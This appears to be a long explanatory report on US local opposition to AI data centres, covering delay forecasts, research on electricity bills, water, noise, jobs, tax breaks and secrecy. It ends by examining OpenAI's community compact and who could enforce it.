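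It is hard to know how many of the delayed projects would have been on time without opponents. A February report by Sightline Climate, a data firm, found that up to half of the world's data-centre projects due in 2026 could be late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Up to 11 gigawatts of that capacity showed no sign of construction, though a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Shortages of power and grid equipment contributed to the delays, as did local opposition. A project can easily face all of these at once, and a developer without a power connection loses little by waiting for a zoning hearing.

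The dollar values also reflect only what developers said they would spend, usually over several years. A developer can announce a large project before securing a power supply or a tenant.

### The 10% estimate

In a note to clients that 财联社 reported, Dan Ives assumed that 10% of planned American data centres, or 80 to 100 sites, "will not happen". He also set out a harsher scenario in which 30% of projects fall through over 18 months. He based neither number on a list of projects that he expects to fail.

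Ives is usually optimistic, so one might expect his guess to be low. He also has a business to promote. He left the brokerage Wedbush in July and now runs Yorkville Ives, a merchant bank that sells advice, finance and research to companies in the AI industry. In his note, he told investors that fewer new data centres would make the existing ones more valuable, and he named Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta as the main winners. He still expected large technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion next year, with growth in that spending peaking in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029.

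Data centres differ so much in size that even a correct count of lost sites would be a poor measure of lost computing capacity. The campus proposed for Janesville would draw 800 megawatts, while Grove City's rule starts at 20. Suppose a developer plans ten sites, nine of 20 megawatts and one of 800. If one site fails, the developer loses 10% of its sites but either 2% or 82% of its capacity, depending on which one fails. Developers can also make up for a lost site by putting more buildings on land where they already have permission.

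Another problem with Ives's calculation is that it assumes the 800 to 1,000 planned centres would otherwise have been built. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein estimated that about two-thirds of planned North American projects were unlikely to be built in any case, according to 东方财富网. Developers often pursue several sites when they need only one. If only 333 of 1,000 planned centres were ever going to be built, blocking 100 at random would stop about 33 of those. The number would be smaller if opponents mostly stop the weakest projects, but could be larger if they mostly stop the biggest and most advanced ones, which attract the most attention.

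Morgan Stanley's estimate is more useful because it is in gigawatts and has dates. The bank expected about 5 gigawatts of American projects to slip from 2028 into 2029, with no effect on construction in 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Morgan Stanley* (2026). It expected new capacity to be flat in 2028 and then grow by nearly 40% in 2029. It also forecast a power shortfall of 44 gigawatts through 2028, about 38% of projected demand. A delay isn't quite the same as a shortfall, but on these numbers a lack of electricity will hold back far more computing than the election will.

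### Whether the centres will get built

Altman's prediction that data centres "will get built" holds even in Ives's harsher scenario, in which 70% of planned sites remain. Demand is also strong. In August the property firm CBRE reported record construction, with only 1.4% of capacity vacant in the main American markets (Vincent, 2026, in *CBRE*). It also reported that local approvals had become a constraint on where companies build, alongside power and fibre-optic connections. Atlanta had overtaken Northern Virginia in construction, so the plans of Georgia's new governor matter more than they would have a few years ago.

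Investors took the election more seriously than Altman did. Parekh described that week's fall in technology shares as the steepest since the pandemic, though he thought the buildout "bends, it doesn't break". The companies also wanted to be seen to respond. Two days after the vote, OpenAI published a set of promises to the communities where it builds (Sataua, 2026, *OpenAI turns on the charm after voters turned on data centers*).

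Cancellations caused by the vote will take longer to appear, because the new governors don't take office until the new year and much of the capacity due in 2027 is already under construction. The threat of a vote can have an effect sooner. MultiState reported that a proposed ban in Monterey Park, California, had discouraged building before the vote.

Some measures may also end up in court, as earlier ones did. In Independence, Missouri, opponents tried to force a vote on tax incentives for a data centre, but a judge ruled in March that the city's ordinance could not be put to a referendum. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. A group of residents sued over that decision, and a property company sued because the town wouldn't let the original organisers withdraw their petitions.

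More votes are due in December. Clarksville, Arkansas, will vote on two measures on bonds for data-centre projects. Mandan, North Dakota, about 200 miles west of Harwood, will vote on a measure to ban data centres, which has "Prohibit Data Centers" in its title.

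## Do data centres raise bills, drain water and bring few jobs?

Data centres bring few permanent jobs for the money spent on them, and they raise electricity costs where power is scarce. Their average effect on household bills over the past decade was small, and researchers disagree about whether they raised or lowered bills. Water use, noise and air pollution vary so much between sites that national averages are of little use to people who live near one.

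Electricity has attracted the most research because demand is large and growing fast. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that data centres now use about 4.5% of American electricity, and expects the share to reach roughly 11.8% by 2030, within a range of 9.5% to 15% (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*).

### How a new large customer changes other people's bills

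Some of a utility's costs, such as fuel, rise with how much electricity it sells. Others, such as power lines, substations and loans for power plants, stay much the same regardless. Utilities recover most of these fixed costs through the price of each kilowatt-hour (kWh), so that price depends partly on how many they sell.

A hypothetical utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 10 billion kWh, a year, so the fixed part of its price is 10 cents per kWh. A new data centre would need another 5 TWh a year, an average of about 570 megawatts. Its effect on other customers' bills depends on how much the utility must spend to serve it.

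| What happens | Fixed costs a year | Sales a year | Fixed part of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data centre | $1,000 million | 10 TWh | 10 cents |
| Serving it costs $300 million a year | $1,300 million | 15 TWh | 8.7 cents |
| Serving it costs $500 million a year | $1,500 million | 15 TWh | 10 cents |
| Serving it costs $800 million a year | $1,800 million | 15 TWh | 12 cents |
| The developer cancels after the utility commits $300 million a year | $1,300 million | 10 TWh | 13 cents |

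The price falls if each new kilowatt-hour costs less to supply than the existing average. At $300 million, the new kilowatt-hours cost 6 cents each, which lowers the average from 10 cents. At $800 million, they cost 16 cents each, which raises it. A household that uses 10,000 kWh a year would save about $133 in the first case and pay $200 more in the second. If the developer cancels, the household pays $300 more because there is no data centre to share the cost.

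A utility is likely to be near the cheap case if it has spare capacity on its lines and in its power plants, and near the expensive case if it has to build a gas plant and a long transmission line while many others are ordering the same equipment.

The example also assumes that the data centre pays the same price as everyone else. Suppose that serving it costs $300 million a year but the utility attracts it with a special rate of 5 cents. The data centre then pays $250 million, so the other customers must cover $1,050 million and their price rises to 10.5 cents, even though the data centre was cheap to serve. Martin and Peskoe, in *How you subsidize Big Tech with your electricity bill*, argue that American utilities use their monopolies to shift the cost of such discounts onto the public. A regulator can instead make the data centre pay a higher rate than other customers. In the $800 million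 case, charging it 16 cents would keep everyone else's price at 10 cents.

### Past effects on household bills

The best-known evidence that data centres lower bills comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities largely fund. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) analyses state electricity prices from 2015 to 2024. A simple comparison between states would be misleading, because companies may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap, which would make data centres look harmless even if they were pushing prices up.

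To get round this, Watten and colleagues used the 1947 plan for the interstate highways, which helps explain where data centres are for reasons unrelated to electricity prices. Data centres need fast fibre, and fibre-optic cables mostly follow those highways, so states with more planned highway tended to get more data centres. The method assumes that, after accounting for population and the size of the economy, the old plan affects today's electricity prices only by attracting data centres. If that is true, price differences linked to planned highway length can be used to estimate the data centres' effect. They estimated that doubling data-centre capacity cut household prices by about 3.5% to 4%, and that growth between 2019 and 2024 cut them by about 6%.

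That "if" is the weak point, because states with long highways differ from other states in many ways, including how easily they can build wind farms. The result did hold up in a check that accounted for the kinds of power plant each state had added. The link between highways and data centres is also weaker than economists usually like for this method, although the team used a statistical test designed for that problem.

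Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Growth?*, found the opposite for nearly the same period. They linked the arrival of data centres between 2010 and 2024 to individual utilities' prices and investments, and estimated that the new data centres raised household rates by 2.1%. At investor-owned utilities, average rates for all customers rose by 5.6%. The increases were smaller where the grid became more fully used, consistent with the worked example. They were larger in "restructured" markets, where utilities typically buy power from competing generators instead of relying on their own plants.

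Other estimates are closer to zero. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of 385 data centres and the 42 utilities serving them by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania. They estimated that the data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised household prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour, or about $1.70 a month for a home using 1,000 kWh. That was about 4% of the rise in household prices over that period. The estimated increase for industrial customers was $5.40 per megawatt-hour, about 15% of the rise in their prices.

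In the same study, the increases came from colocation centres, which rent space to other businesses. The researchers could not detect any increases from centres owned by the large technology companies. AI developers use both kinds, so a big company's name on a project is weak evidence of who will pay for its power.

At the University of Southern California, Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt found that doubling a utility's data-centre capacity went with a 0.62% rise in household prices, or less than $1 a month. Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026), a blog summary of several papers, reports that the effect appeared mainly at cooperatives and city-owned utilities and was not statistically significant at investor-owned ones. Meeks and colleagues found the effect concentrated at investor-owned utilities, so the two teams disagree on both who is affected and by how much. The New Jersey State Policy Lab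 (2026) found no statistically significant effect on bills in that state at the utility level, where regulators set rates.

| Study | Years | Estimated effect on household prices or bills |
|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | 2019–2024 | about 6% lower |
| Meeks and colleagues | 2010–2024 | 2.1% higher |
| Harvard and Pennsylvania, from Nordqvist | 2020–2025 | $1.70 per megawatt-hour higher |
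| Ryu and Hiatt, from Bot Mutiny | not given | 0.62% higher for each doubling of capacity |
| New Jersey State Policy Lab | not given | no significant effect |

On a monthly bill of $150, the percentage estimates in the table range from a decrease of $9 to an increase of about $3. Even the higher figure would explain little of the rise in American bills. Average prices rose by about 5% a year from 2021 to 2024, roughly in line with inflation. In California they rose by nearly 40% over the same period, mostly because of wildfire costs, although few data centres were built there. Virginia, where data centres use more than a fifth of the electricity, had increases close to the national average. According to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a literature review from Columbia University, prices began to outpace inflation in 2025, for reasons that differed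 by region and went beyond growing demand.

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, paid the consultancy E3 to review 11 studies. E3 reached a similar view, concluding that the link between electricity demand and household rates is more complicated than public debate suggests. Independent work supports that conclusion.

### Where power is short

Most of these studies use data that end in 2024 and cover unusual years, when many utilities had spare equipment because American electricity demand had been flat for about two decades. More recent evidence from wholesale markets, where utilities buy power to resell, is much less reassuring.

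In a wholesale market, the grid operator calls on the cheapest power plants first and works upwards until it has enough power. The last plant it needs sets the price that all of them receive. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, simulates this hour by hour for 23 American regions. It estimates that data centres had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationally and 15% in northern Virginia by 2025, and that the national figure would reach 12.3% by 2028. About half of the extra money was a windfall for plants that would have run anyway. Because regions trade power, places with few data centres paid more too.

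Wholesale electricity prices can rise while retail prices fall. A data centre can make each unit of power more expensive to buy while spreading the cost of the wires over more customers, and a household's bill depends on which effect is larger.

The most striking figures come from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, including northern Virginia, where there is a huge cluster of data centres. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. Every plant receives the same "capacity" price, set by the last plant needed, so a small shortage can be very expensive. Suppose an operator needs 100 gigawatts and the last plant's price is $30 per megawatt per day. If data centres raise the need to 103 gigawatts and the extra plants' price is $270, the operator pays $270 per megawatt per day for all 103 gigawatts.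 Demand has grown by 3%, and the total cost has risen more than ninefold.

PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt per day in a single auction, then to between $325 and $333, where price caps held it, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report by New Jersey's utility regulator (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026).

Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that watches PJM's markets, attributes $29.4 billion of the cost of the last four auctions to data centres. Utility Dive (2026) reported that this was 46% of the total, and that data centres added $10.48 to the wholesale cost of each megawatt-hour from January to July 2026 through capacity payments alone. If utilities passed that on evenly, a home using 1,000 kWh a month would pay about $10.50 more a month, six times the Harvard and Pennsylvania estimate. The $10.48 is still only 9% of PJM's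 wholesale cost per megawatt-hour, which rose by 46% in a year while average demand grew by about 2%.

The monitor's figures show what customers would save if the data centres' demand disappeared. They don't show that data centres are the only cause of the higher price, because a faster supply of new power plants would also have kept it down. For the year from June 2027, PJM secured a reserve of 14.4% above expected peak demand, against a target of 20%. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the shortfall to both a surge in data-centre demand and delays in the supply of equipment. Lahvis and colleagues report that PJM expects its summer peak to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030, so the shortage may last.

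Some customers in PJM don't pay these prices in full. A utility that owns power plants both pays and receives capacity payments, and regulators can use the income to hold bills down. That fits the finding by Meeks and colleagues that data centres raise prices more in restructured markets.

EPRI's results and the monitor's can therefore both be right. For much of the past decade, new demand often resembled the $300 million case in the worked example, but in PJM it now resembles the $800 million case. Watten and colleagues warn that their result may not hold if shortages of turbines, transformers or permits make new supply more expensive than existing supply.

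### Paying for grid upgrades and for projects that never arrive

In a study published in *Nature Energy* in November, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that the bill for grid equipment linked to data centres' growth was $8.25 billion on four large American grids in 2025. Data centres paid $3.12 billion of it, or 38%, and residents paid most of the rest, according to Bot Mutiny. The burden was heaviest for lower-income rural households, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026).

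Grid operators often divide the cost of new power lines according to past electricity use, and an unbuilt data centre has no past use. Existing customers therefore pay for lines they don't need, sometimes in another state. Feng and You found that residents of New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Ohio help pay for upgrades linked to data centres in Virginia.

The study is weaker evidence about monthly bills, because a household can pay part of the cost of a new line and still benefit if the data centre later pays its share of other costs. Some of its price estimates are also disputed. Feng and You put the rise in wholesale prices in the southern San Francisco Bay Area at almost 20%, while the Dallas researchers found little effect in most of California. Hiatt found that congestion costs rose by $1.45 to $2.30 per megawatt-hour at points on the Californian grid near data centres, according to the National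 Center for Energy Analytics' *Don't Blame the Data Centers*. That would be about 4% to 6% of a wholesale price of $40, so data centres probably do raise local prices, but perhaps by well below 20%.

Cancelled projects are a bigger danger to households than successful ones, as the 13-cent case shows, and late projects have the same effect until they open. In PJM, customers are already committed to paying for demand that may never exist. Data centres accounted for $6.5 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction, and Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of that was for centres not yet built.

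Many of those forecasts look too high. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's household customers, objected that PJM's utilities were predicting a combined 32 gigawatts of new data-centre demand for 2028. At about $30 billion per gigawatt, that would cost nearly $1 trillion in PJM alone, far more than the whole country was spending. Bernstein's analysts had similar doubts about planned projects across North America.

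Regulators can protect households by making developers pay whether or not they use the power. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator told new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they request, for up to 12 years. Requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, apparently because many developers were not sure enough of their plans to commit to paying. In the worked example, if the developer cancelled but still owed 85% of the $300 million, other customers would pay about 10.5 cents instead of 13.

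Such a contract protects customers only while it lasts. Meta's data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana, needs an estimated 2.2 gigawatts and $3 billion of new power infrastructure, according to Harvard Magazine's *How AI Could Be Raising Your Energy Bill* (2025). The 2.2 gigawatts is about twice the peak demand of New Orleans. Meta's original contract with the utility Entergy runs for 15 years, but gas plants typically operate for 30 or more. If Meta leaves when the contract ends, other customers could be left paying for the plants.

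### Water

Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water, and very little of that water returns to the local supply. Others use fans and chillers, or circulate the same liquid through a sealed loop. These designs can use almost no water once filled, but removing heat without evaporation usually takes more electricity, especially in hot weather.

That choice moves some of the water use elsewhere, because many power plants evaporate water too. In its *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons on site in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed another 211 billion gallons, about 12 times as much. A company can therefore truthfully say that a data centre uses hardly any water, even if a power station 100 miles away uses a great deal to supply its electricity.

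Data centres' on-site water use is small nationally. Their 17 billion gallons a year is about 47 million gallons a day, roughly an eighth of 1% of the approximately 39 billion gallons that American public water systems withdraw daily. Water use will grow. Fengqi You and colleagues, whose earlier research is described in Inside Climate News' *‘It’s Not Too Late’*, projected that AI servers in the United States could have a water footprint of 731 million to 1,125 million cubic metres (about 190 billion to 300 billion gallons) a year by 2030, including the water used to generate their electricity.

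Data centres can still strain a town that is short of water. In The Dalles, Oregon, a city of about 16,000 people, Google's data centres used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the water the city supplied. That averages nearly a million gallons a day, about twice the level at which Grove City's new rule would require a public vote. Annual totals can also hide peak demand, because evaporative cooling needs the most water on hot days, when gardens and farms do too.

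Most data centres use much less water than those in The Dalles. Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission found in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that most of the state's data centres used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more. But Bloomberg calculated in 2025 that about two-thirds of the data centres built or planned since 2022 were in areas of high water stress, where people already use much of the available supply.

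A resident therefore needs to know how a proposed centre will be cooled, how much water it will take on the hottest day and where that water comes from. Cooling with treated wastewater strains a town's water supply much less than using drinking water from a falling aquifer.

### Noise and air pollution

Cooling fans and chillers run day and night, and their steady hum can be hard to ignore even when it isn't loud. Many local noise limits use a decibel scale that gives little weight to low frequencies, so a site can comply with the rules and still keep people awake. The Virginia auditors recommended giving local governments clear authority to require a noise study before approving a project.

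Noise is much less of a problem at a distance. Sound from a small source drops by about six decibels each time the distance doubles, although it fades more slowly near a long row of machines. Complaints about noise are therefore mostly about putting data centres beside homes, and Altman's remark about having "a lot of space" is a better response to them than to complaints about electricity.

Most data centres keep diesel generators for power cuts. Diesel exhaust is harmful, but the generators are usually idle apart from brief tests. In northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, state auditors found that the generators produced less than 4% of the region's nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. The generators produced 0.1% or less of the region's fine particles.

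Gas turbines that supply a data centre all day are a much greater concern. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed turbines at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, because it wanted more power than the grid could provide at first. In 2025, environmental lawyers counted 35 turbines there, operating without air permits. xAI treated them as temporary equipment that did not need permits, and in July the county health department approved 15. Tests for the city found no dangerous pollution levels, but the lawyers objected that they left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog.

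More sites may do the same while grid connections are slow. New turbines take about six years to arrive, according to a Reuters report that Bot Mutiny summarises, so developers are buying second-hand ones and units based on jet engines. Older or smaller turbines can be dirtier than a modern power plant unless the owner fits good pollution controls.

Pollution from the power plants that supply data centres also matters, though it rarely affects people living near the data centres themselves. National Geographic's *The Most Powerful Data Centers Use as Much Electricity as an Entire State* (2026) describes a study of roughly 400 of the largest American sites, most of which run on electricity from fossil fuels. Together, the sites use about as much power as Michigan or Tennessee.

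### Jobs

A data centre employs far more people during construction than after it opens. The Virginia auditors estimated that a typical building of 250,000 square feet employs about 1,500 construction workers at its busiest. Once open, it needs about 50 full-time staff, including contractors, to maintain the electrical and cooling systems, replace faulty machines and guard the site.

Meta's Louisiana project is larger but similar in proportion. When Meta announced the $10 billion project in December 2024, it expected 5,000 construction workers at the peak and at least 500 permanent jobs. That is up to $20 million for each permanent job. A car factory costing the same would normally employ several times as many people.

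Five hundred jobs would still matter a great deal in Richland Parish, which has about 20,000 residents, if local people get them, though they would make little difference in a large city. The state also predicted about 1,000 indirect jobs at suppliers and local businesses, but such forecasts depend heavily on assumptions about where workers live and spend their wages.

Supporters can fairly point out that where companies keep building, one temporary construction job leads to the next. An electrician in northern Virginia could have spent most of a career on data centres. The auditors credited the industry with about 74,000 jobs across Virginia, most of them tied to construction. But a county that gets a single campus won't have that continuous work, and these jobs last only as long as the building boom. Gallup's respondents who favoured a local data centre for the jobs were right about the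 construction phase, but many probably expected more permanent work than they would get.

### Tax breaks

More than 30 states offer data centres tax breaks, most often an exemption from sales tax on computers and other equipment. The exemption is worth a lot because AI chips are expensive and companies replace them every few years, so a state can lose revenue from the same building repeatedly.

Virginia's exemption saved companies $928 million in the 2023 budget year, according to the state auditors. In 2025, Good Jobs First, which tracks business subsidies and is critical of many of them, found that at least ten states were losing more than $100 million a year. The cost is also hard to predict. Texas had raised its forecast for a single year from $130 million to $1 billion in less than two years.

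Local governments often do much better out of data centres than states do, because they can tax the buildings and the machines inside. Among the Virginia localities the auditors examined, data centres provided between less than 1% of local revenue and 31%, the figure for Loudoun County, which has used the money to keep taxes on homes down. A county that waives most of the property tax on a data centre to attract it gives up the main benefit of having one.

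A tax break may still be sensible for one state if the company would otherwise have built in another. In 2019 Virginia's auditors estimated that 90% of the investment receiving the exemption would not have come to the state without it. The case is much weaker for the country as a whole, because if data centres "will get built" anyway, as Altman says, most of this money affects only where they go.

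### Secrecy

Many residents first hear of a data centre months after officials began discussing it. Developers often ask those officials to sign non-disclosure agreements and may buy land through companies with unfamiliar names. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington found that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or planned data centres had signed such agreements.

Developers have an ordinary commercial reason for secrecy. Landowners will ask for more money if they learn that Google or Meta is buying, and rivals may learn where a company is expanding. That can justify keeping the buyer's name private during land negotiations, but it is a poor reason to hide how much water or power the site will need once a council is considering whether to approve it.

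The city of The Dalles sued to stop *The Oregonian* from obtaining Google's water figures, which Google regarded as a trade secret. The city gave up in December 2022, after more than a year, and the public learned only then that Google was using over a quarter of the city's water supply. Publishing the figures did Google no obvious commercial harm.

Electricity deals can be just as difficult to examine. Utilities often file special contracts with regulators confidentially, so outsiders can't check whether a data centre is paying for the equipment it needs. *AI data centers* (Neuman, 2026) reported how hard it is to determine what households pay for data centres and what they gain, and confidential contracts are part of the reason.

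More disclosure is possible. Since 2024 the European Union has required every data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report its energy and sustainability performance, and the European Commission publishes what it collects, according to Constantin. That threshold is far below the 800 megawatts planned for Janesville. The United States has no equivalent national rule, though OpenAI's November promises cover NDAs as well as power and water.

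### Which complaints hold up

Complaints about secrecy and the lack of permanent jobs are well founded almost everywhere, because non-disclosure agreements are common and even large sites need few staff. The complaint about tax breaks is strong against state governments, but weaker in a county that taxes data centres fully and spends the money on its residents.

A data centre's effect on electricity bills depends on the grid and the developer's contract. People in PJM's territory have good reason to complain about their bills, even if they live hundreds of miles from a data centre. Where a utility has spare capacity and the developer must pay even if it cancels, a data centre could well lower its neighbours' bills. The harm from water use, noise and generators depends on the site, and a developer can avoid most of it by choosing the right cooling system, building away from homes and connecting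 to the grid before opening.

Data centres are not the main reason that American electricity prices have risen since 2020, and they are not close to exhausting the country's water. There is also little evidence that companies systematically place them in poor or minority communities. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber found no such pattern, but they expect disputes over new sites to move increasingly to the least populated parts of the country. Local governments there often have few staff to check a developer's figures.

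## What has OpenAI promised the places where it builds, and who can enforce it?

OpenAI has promised to pay for the power that its future data centres use, to protect other electricity customers if it cancels a project, and to publish each site's water and electricity use. The promises cover only sites that OpenAI owns and operates, which leaves out most of those it has announced. They are also voluntary, so residents can count on them only where a utility contract, a regulator's rule or an agreement with a local government contains the same terms.

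OpenAI made its promises in the National Community Compact, which it published on 5 November, two days after the election, alongside proposals for new laws called the Compute Campus Policy Blueprint. OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* introduced both documents. "Compute campus" is the company's new name for a large data-centre site. Each future campus will have its own local compact, combining a common list of commitments with local priorities. OpenAI says it will consult residents early enough for them to influence its plans and will name a local contact for the life of the campus.

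### What the compact covers

The first promise on the common list, in Slashdot's *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities* (2026), is that OpenAI will pay in full for its electricity and the infrastructure that supplies it. This responds to the complaint that households subsidise power lines and discounts for data centres.

But where power is scarce, a data centre can pay all its own costs and still make electricity more expensive for everyone else. Suppose again that data centres raise a grid's needs from 100 gigawatts to 103, and that the price of capacity rises from $30 to $270 per megawatt per day. The data centres pay $810,000 a day for their 3 gigawatts, while the other customers' bill rises from $3 million a day to $27 million. A promise that data centres will pay their own costs does not cover any of that $24 million increase.

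OpenAI's earlier promises were broader than the November one. In January it promised to pay its way "so that our operations don't increase your electricity prices", and in July it told residents of Effingham County, Georgia, that their rates would not go up because of its project there. The November promise is easier to check because a regulator can add up what OpenAI has paid, but can only estimate what prices would have been without its operations.

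A cancelled project can leave households paying for power lines and plants that nobody needs. OpenAI says it will provide financial assurances "before major spending begins", in case a project is delayed, reduced or cancelled. A financial assurance can be a cash deposit, a bank's letter of credit or the company's own guarantee, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify which, or how much it will cover. The form matters because OpenAI would be most likely to cancel several projects at once if it ran short of money. Its own guarantee would then be worth little, but a bank would still have to pay under a letter of credit.

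OpenAI has promised to write a water plan for each campus, publish the site's water use and "prioritize" cooling systems that use little water. The word "prioritize" leaves room for exceptions, but publishing water use would prevent a repeat of the dispute in The Dalles, where the public waited more than a year for Google's figures. Annual totals hide summer peaks, so residents would still benefit from asking for monthly or daily figures in their local compact.

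The noise clause is less clear. In its own text, OpenAI promises to publish construction plans and independent noise studies "before operations begin and annually afterward", but Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, reported that it would share plans and noise projections before construction. Residents need the earlier date because a bad result after the building is finished can lead to quieter fans or a sound wall, but comes too late to move the site.

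The clause on non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) also comes in two versions. According to the announcement, OpenAI will not use NDAs with public officials. Sataua describes a promise not to *require* them as a condition of talks, which would still let an official sign one voluntarily. Both versions make exceptions for security, trade secrets and "proprietary or competitively sensitive information", which are what companies normally use NDAs to protect. Google regarded even its water use as a trade secret. OpenAI's separate promise to publish water and electricity use should stop it from hiding those figures once a site is running, but it could still keep the price it pays for power confidential.

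OpenAI will also publish the number of jobs it expects to create, work with unions and training providers, and report each year on hiring and apprenticeships. Job forecasts already exist for its two largest new projects. Lannigan reported in *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center in Effingham County* that the Georgia campus could create up to 1,000 permanent jobs, or $20 million of investment per job, the same as at Meta's site in Louisiana. OpenAI predicts 2,500 long-term jobs in Pike County, Ohio. Both forecasts come to about 310 jobs per gigawatt, so they may come from the same rule of thumb rather than from a staffing plan for either site. A yearly count of people hired would be much more useful than these forecasts.

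### What is new

OpenAI made its first general promises to host communities in January, in *Stargate Community* (2026). Stargate, announced a year earlier, is the company's programme to build 10 gigawatts of American data centres with partners by 2029. OpenAI made more specific pledges for Georgia in July and Ohio in August. The table compares the November list with the January commitments and the Ohio pledges.

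| | January, Stargate | August, Ohio | November, compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | Every Stargate site | Pike County | Future sites OpenAI owns and operates |
| Power and grid costs | Project or its partners pay | SB Energy pays for grid upgrades | OpenAI pays |
| Assurances against cancellation | None | None | Before major spending |
| Cooling | Preference for low water use | Closed-loop, air-cooled | Preference for low water use |
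| Published water and power use | No | Yearly | Yes, for each site |
| Independent noise studies | No | No | Yes |
| Limit on NDAs | No | No | Yes, with exceptions |
| Jobs | Training academies | Forecast and yearly hiring report | Forecast and yearly hiring report |

The main additions in the November list are the assurances, the noise studies and the limit on NDAs. OpenAI had already pledged a yearly report in Ohio, and it promised Georgia something stronger. According to Data Centre Magazine's *OpenAI*, the company plans annual independent audits there, which matter because OpenAI would otherwise be assessing its own performance. The only independent checks in the November list are the noise studies.

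The Georgia project, called Camellia, is a 1,400-acre site where OpenAI is contracting for 3.2 gigawatts from the utility Georgia Power, delivered in stages between 2028 and 2032. Sataua reports that OpenAI has committed $80 million to the county beyond its taxes, or 0.4% of the project's $20 billion cost. That includes $4.8 million for free school meals for all of the county's 14,000 students. According to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Will Pay $4.8M for Effingham School Meals*, the grant covers this school year. Families have no promise of a second year, and repeating the grant annually would use up the $80 million in less than 17 years.

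The Ohio package is less generous than its headline total. In August, OpenAI (2026) put the benefits for Pike County and Ohio residents at more than $160 million. That includes $40 million each from OpenAI and the developer SB Energy for community funds, and up to $84 million in credits for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The credits, about half of the total, go to college students across the state and cost OpenAI less than their list price. Pike County's share is the $80 million in community funds, half of which SB Energy had promised before OpenAI joined. Some of the spending does follow local requests. Families named childcare as a priority, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) reports that the two companies have put $6 million towards it.

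### Sites that partners own

Partners build and own most of OpenAI's data centres, and OpenAI rents the computers or the building. According to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age*, it uses partners to build faster, reduce its risk and stay free to change plans as the technology changes. The same page describes a search for many more sites. The compact will not cover any future campus that OpenAI leases, so OpenAI can decide how many communities the compact covers by choosing how to structure its deals.

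Effingham County looks like the first major site to qualify, because OpenAI is designing and developing the project itself. Pike County is far larger, at about 8 gigawatts of computing equipment, but it doesn't qualify because SB Energy will "build, own, and operate" the data centre and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. But OpenAI promised in August to draw up an Ohio Community Compact with residents, and it can choose to include the November terms.

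The lease also means that SB Energy, not OpenAI, is to pay for the grid upgrades and new transmission lines in Ohio. OpenAI will start paying only as finished capacity becomes available. If the project stopped halfway, other customers' protection from those costs would depend on SB Energy's agreement with the utility. OpenAI's promise to pay for the power it uses wouldn't help them, because OpenAI wouldn't yet be using any.

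The January commitments cover every Stargate site, including those that partners own, and describe how partners will pay for power in Wisconsin, Michigan and Texas. The November list is more detailed but covers fewer places.

The developer Related Digital is building a data centre of about 1.4 gigawatts in Saline Township, a farming community near Ann Arbor, Michigan. The data centre is for OpenAI and Oracle, the software and cloud-computing company. The compact doesn't apply to it, both because OpenAI won't own the site and because the project was under way long before November.

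In September 2025, the township board voted against rezoning the land. Related Digital and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land, and the board settled within weeks because it feared the cost of losing. The settlement let the project go ahead, limited its noise and water use, and provided about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and other local purposes. Residents were still protesting at the site in July 2026, when a Bloomberg photographer took the picture that illustrates Sataua's article.

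OpenAI says the power arrangement in Saline is "designed to help ensure" that other customers see no effect on their supply or rates. The utility, DTE Energy, will use its existing power plants and a new battery system that the project pays for. Michigan's utility regulator approved the contracts in December 2025, on the condition that DTE's other customers would not cover any shortfall. The state's attorney general objected that the regulator approved them without a full public hearing and that much of the contracts' text was blacked out.

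People in Saline have some protections that a court or regulator can enforce, but none comes from OpenAI's compact. They got those protections only after their elected board said no and was sued. In the compact, OpenAI promises residents a say while plans can change, but it doesn't give communities the right to refuse. A limit on NDAs would not have changed the outcome in Saline.

### Who could enforce the promises

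A company's published pledge to the public is usually not a contract, because nobody has agreed to give anything in return. A resident could try to show that they relied on a specific promise and lost money as a result, but this would be difficult for someone whose complaint is a slightly higher electricity bill. A state attorney general might sue if a pledge was deceptive when OpenAI made it, but missing a target later would not in itself make the pledge deceptive.

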